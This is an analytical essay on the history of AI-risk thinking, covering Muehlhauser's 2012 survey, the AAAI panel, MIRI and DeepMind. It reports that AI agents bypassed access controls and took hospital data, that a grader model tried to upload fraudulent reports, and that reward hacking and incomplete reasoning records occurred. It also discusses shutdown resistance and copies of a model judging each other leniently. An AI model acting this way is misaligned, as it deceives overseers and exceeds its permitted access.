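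The incidents are also a reason not to be easily reassured. OpenAI disclosed four in mid-October that had all happened in June, and it had not learned of three of them until August or September. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks that automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training because they did not detect it. This resembles wireheading. Muehlhauser complained in 2012 that machine ethicists had neglected that problem.

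The absence of a catastrophe so far provides very little evidence about whether people would lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Nobody has built such a system, so the record up to now would be the same either way. The record does count against anyone who expected weaker machines to cause a disaster by now. Similarly, 19 incidents with today's agents do not establish that a superintelligence would escape. They show only that, as of 2026, current methods do not reliably make capable systems respect limits.

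### The warnings about crime, opacity and simulated feeling

The panel's warning about malicious software was its best forecast. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations. The criminal also used the agent to help choose which data to take and to examine the victims' finances to set the ransom. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the same tool against about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

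The panel had imagined malware that acts alone from inside a victim's phone, whereas the hackers of 2025 operated a commercial model from outside. The forecast was wrong about the mechanism but right that software would reason about particular victims with little human labour, and that both criminals and governments would use it. Horvitz and Selman had recommended work on defences about sixteen years before these attacks. Horvitz repeated the warning in 2014 and added that such malware might run experiments to improve its own skills.

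The panel did not foresee that some of the break-ins would involve no criminal. It assigned malicious use and loss of control to separate groups. OpenAI's agents bypassed access controls as an intruder would, although nobody had asked them to.

The panel also asked for systems that explain themselves. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's investigators could read doubts in their agents' records. But these records are not always complete. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answer in test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In Epoch's test, Sol's write-up similarly left out the repeated runs that had inflated its score. The panel identified the right problem, but fluent explanations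 may make it harder to notice that the problem remains.

The panel was also early to worry about machines that appear to care. In 2025 Fang and colleagues published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. This was a correlation, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people.

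### How the panelists' views changed

The first sign of a shift came from the panel's chair, Horvitz. The panel had proposed to reassure people about loss of control of AI, but in 2014 he treated it as a question to study. His memo founding the One Hundred Year Study, a Stanford University programme that reports on AI every five years, lists loss of control as one of 18 topics for research. He asks whether it is possible, how it might arise and what people could do to make it less likely. He still allowed that the fears might be unfounded, writing that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted" and asking whether fear of losing control might slow down valuable research.

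Selman went further in his slides from about the same time, reporting a "change in sentiment among a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. He admitted that the field had not anticipated deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. Arel had criticised the panel on the same ground. Selman still listed commonsense reasoning among the unknowns. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Ordinary chatbots now pass what was then a serious test, working out that "it" means the table.

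Selman saw no consensus on what to do. Under the heading "Friendly AI by design", he suggested provable limits on a system's behaviour, or separate AI modules to watch over it. Selman, a chair of the sceptical panel, had therefore taken up Yudkowsky's term within a few years of the interim report. The idea of AI watchers has since run into problems. Forlini describes an incident on 6 October 2026 in which one of the models OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

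Other panelists remained unconvinced. In 2016 one of them, Oren Etzioni, asked AAAI's fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away and a quarter said it would never arrive. He presented the replies as evidence that experts did not see a threat, but someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years may still think it dangerous.

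The split became public in May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers say in their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that they verified signatories by email or personal contact. At least three of the 25 people listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* signed: Selman, McAllester and Michael Wellman. McAllester had already taken the possibility of a chain reaction seriously in 2009. Andrew Ng disagreed with the statement. He named pandemics, climate change and asteroids as the real existential risks, and argued that AI should go faster because it would help with them. Moravec had made much the same case in 1988.

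Surveys of AI researchers also show a change, though not agreement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That is 38 years after the panel reported, near the short end of its members' range of 20 to 1,000 years for human-level AI. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of the survey's respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

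AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered its survey, mostly academics, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Their doubt was narrower than the panel's doubt about an intelligence explosion, because the question did not cover new methods, including any that AI systems help to find. They also answered more than a year before METR's assessment.

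## How well the survey holds up as history

Muehlhauser wrote as an insider, since he ran one of the two institutes he counted. He apologises for giving his colleague Yudkowsky more space than Hanson or Bostrom, but not for the passage on his own time in charge, which lists the institute's first strategic plan, its first donor database and better bookkeeping. He presents it as good news that the institute had more peer-reviewed papers forthcoming in 2012 than it had published from 2001 to 2011, but this also suggests that few outside experts had reviewed its earlier work.

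Muehlhauser's account of the institute's founding is misleading. He writes that Yudkowsky and two others discussed an organisation "specializing in AI safety" in May 2000, but the institute set out to build AI. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" shows that safety was part of the plan, but Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's history of the field describes a later shift from trying to create or hasten advanced AI to dealing with its dangers. Muehlhauser doesn't mention this shift, although a history of how people came to worry about AI should include how the institute itself did.

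### People and ideas he left out

Burden and his co-authors provide a useful check on Muehlhauser's selection because they wrote from outside the institute, though they share its concern and end by urging readers to redouble their efforts. They too build their account of the 2000s around Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so Muehlhauser's choice of central figures was reasonable.

They give more space to arguments, however, and the survey's omission of one of these is a serious gap. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. For similar reasons, it will tend to acquire resources, improve itself and resist changes to its goal. Minsky had feared that an accident of design would lead a machine to put its goals ahead of ours, but Omohundro's argument implies that a machine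 could come into conflict with people without any such accident, just by competently pursuing a harmless-sounding goal.

Burden also reports the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that engineers build aeroplanes with the windows closed, even though most possible arrangements of the windows leave some open. Developers might likewise avoid dangerous tendencies even if most possible designs have them, but that depends on whether they can detect those tendencies in time.

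Muehlhauser knew of Omohundro's idea, or at least of Bostrom's version of it. Writing as lukeprog, he pointed out the same tendencies in the program in *The Adolescence of P1*. But he organised much of the survey around people's careers, so it mentions Bostrom's 470 media interviews but leaves out the idea. He also left out Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In 2016 Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell credited Wiener with clearly stating in 1960 the danger of deploying a machine more intelligent than the people who set its objectives.

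Muehlhauser does not discuss neural networks. The technical work he describes mostly assumes that designers will write down an AI's goals and reasoning in mathematical form. A few months after the survey, a neural network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing down its goals, and then try to find out what it has learned, so much of the later safety research consists of experiments on trained systems. Muehlhauser could not have known about AlexNet, but Arel was recommending deep learning in print that same year, so the idea was available to anyone looking for routes to general AI.

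### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

The omission of DeepMind is harder to excuse, because the company's name first appeared in public at the institute's own conference, the Singularity Summit, held every year since 2006. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended that year's event, where Thiel was among the speakers. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes how Demis Hassabis, a games designer turned neuroscientist, spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak. In August 2010 he gave a talk there on building AGI, with a DeepMind logo in the corner of his opening slide. His real aim was to get a minute with Thiel, who later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that the company raised.

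Shane Legg, one of Hassabis's co-founders, was also part of these circles. On Halloween 2009 he lectured on "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people at a meeting of British transhumanists. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide, a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. In March 2012 DeepMind was still a small firm with little to show, and Muehlhauser may not have seen its importance. But he credits the summits with giving the institute access to business elites, without mentioning that an AGI company had used the summits to reach the institute's main donor.

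One reading of this history is that the movement spread caution to the people who were going to build AI anyway. Hodson reports that before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. His source was anonymous, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. Sebastian Mallaby writes in his history of DeepMind that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safety. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, describes Hassabis's hope of bringing the best developers into one team.

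The other reading is that the movement helped to start the race it feared. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind to get funding. Altman had reason to tease a critic, but Hassabis did meet the investor he wanted through the summit. Even DeepMind's safety precautions added to the competition. By Mallaby's account, the company invited Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board, and the two men used what they heard there to help set up OpenAI as a rival.

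The evidence for the second reading is somewhat stronger, because the investment is well documented and the single careful project that people hoped for never happened. That doesn't make the movement responsible for DeepMind, since Hassabis was already talking in 1997 about a program that would beat the best human Go player, and he might have found £1.4 million elsewhere. Thiel also cared less about safety than his donations to the institute might suggest. He told the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. Without these founders, companies with no interest in safety might now lead the field.

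### Whether humanity was lucky

Muehlhauser's remark that humanity was lucky depends on early AI scientists having expected quick success. Muehlhauser (2016) studied the old forecasts properly, to see whether the field's record of overpromising was a reason to distrust new predictions. He found that some of the earliest researchers, though not all, had thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. He also concluded that later writers commonly exaggerate the early hype.

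His study gives reasons to be careful with two famous quotations. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The best evidence of what researchers expected is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

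Some early researchers were indeed optimistic, such as Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. But most early papers on AI give no date, and Muehlhauser allows that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the question. His 2012 remark about early optimism therefore applies to fewer people than a reader would suppose. Good fits the description of an early optimist better than most, since he guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but he was also the one calling for safeguards.

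Muehlhauser also gave the sceptics more credit in 2016. The survey leaves out the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI. When Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and thought AI researchers had hardly answered them. He also quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. Shannon imagined a machine in which no single component had an easily described job, which is a fair description of a modern neural network.

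The 2016 study also contains a warning that applies to the survey. About 70 per cent of the 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from the first AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s mailing lists and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012, most of which appeared on LessWrong. Contractors working with his old institute had collected the forecasts, and he thought that people from other social networks might have found quite different ones. He had used much the same network to write his history in 2012. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Many of the warnings he collected in 2012 have the same defect. Butler and Turing, for example, gave no date by which they could be proved wrong.

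### What became of the two institutes

The Singularity Institute sold the "Singularity" brand and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and concentrated on the mathematics of reasoning and goals. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 and called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In *The Problem*, its public statement of the case, MIRI still relies on Good's intelligence explosion and adds that people can redesign digital systems quickly.

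Muehlhauser mentioned in the survey that Bostrom was working on a book about superintelligence. In May 2013 he gave a 75 per cent chance that it would appear between October 2013 and April 2014, and that September he moved the range to between March 2014 and June 2015. *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Burden notes that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and thinks the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Deep learning was attracting money and talent at the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from the book's. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring and fundraising at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

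By then the field no longer depended on either of them. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical problems. Funding grew even faster. Muehlhauser had dated the modern Singularity Institute to Thiel's gift of $100,000 in 2006. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to one new centre on security and emerging technology, and in 2021 the investor Jaan Tallinn gave away $15 to $20 million, much of it for AI safety.

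Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 and worked on its AI grants. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the organisation, had published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012, two months after the survey, and advised against donating to it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's record is still disputed. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* charges that the organisation had mistaken views on when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and let those views control its funding. The post invites readers to refute this.

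### Good's plan for an ethical machine

One of the older ideas in the survey has aged unusually well. In 1982, when most AI researchers were writing rules by hand, Good proposed giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people had called ethical, along with examples of people discussing ethics. The machine would use these to work out one or more consistent general theories of ethics, detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations.

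Current language models learn in a partly similar way. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many moral judgements and arguments. In a common next step, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A scores two points higher. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In 2022 Anthropic added written principles, which a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers and to judge between pairs of them.

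Current training resembles Good's proposal but doesn't produce the theory he wanted. He wanted the machine to produce an explicit and consistent account of ethics, which people could presumably read and argue with. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. When current developers use explicit principles, people write them and the model applies them, whereas Good wanted the machine to derive them. Good's examples would also show what people consider ethical, while a person comparing two chatbot answers may choose the more helpful or the more convincing one. Burden warns that a sufficiently advanced system trained for approval could learn to deceive the people who grade it.

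Good's 1982 proposal also covers only a machine's knowledge and leaves out its motivation, which he had said in 1970 that people must watch. A machine might work out an excellent theory of ethics and not act on it. OpenAI's agent, for instance, took the hospital data despite its own written doubts. Good also considered building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems. That would be riskier, because people would have to trust its answers before they knew whether its motives were good.

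### Whether the decision theory mattered

Muehlhauser was proudest of the community's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Yudkowsky's theory deals with agents that can predict or copy one another. Suppose that two identical programs must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or betray the other. By a standard argument, each should betray, because it does better by betraying whatever the other does. Yudkowsky's theory implies that each should cooperate, because identical programs will make the same choice, and both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

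This work has had almost no direct influence on how companies make AI safer today. Training on human preferences does not use it, and neither do the usual methods of testing models or examining their internal workings. Of the four research programmes Burden describes, only MIRI's own, embedded agency, continues this mathematical approach. He doubts it can produce results in time if ordinary deep learning leads to superintelligence.

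MIRI's mathematical research did leave a useful concept, corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system or switch it off. Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 why this is difficult for a machine that maximises a numerical goal. The machine will resist being switched off if its goal scores shutdown too low, and will try to make people switch it off if the score is too high. If the designers make shutting down and continuing score exactly the same, the machine may take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the results are poor. AI companies now use the term, though they try to achieve corrigibility through training rather than through that mathematics.

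Some people also moved from one kind of work to the other. Paul Christiano wrote a paper on logic with Yudkowsky and two others in 2013, then led the 2017 paper that established training on human preferences for modern neural networks. The later method doesn't depend on the earlier mathematics. The decision theory may still become relevant, because companies now run many copies of the same model and sometimes use one to check another's work. A model that reasoned as Yudkowsky recommends might judge its copies' work too leniently.
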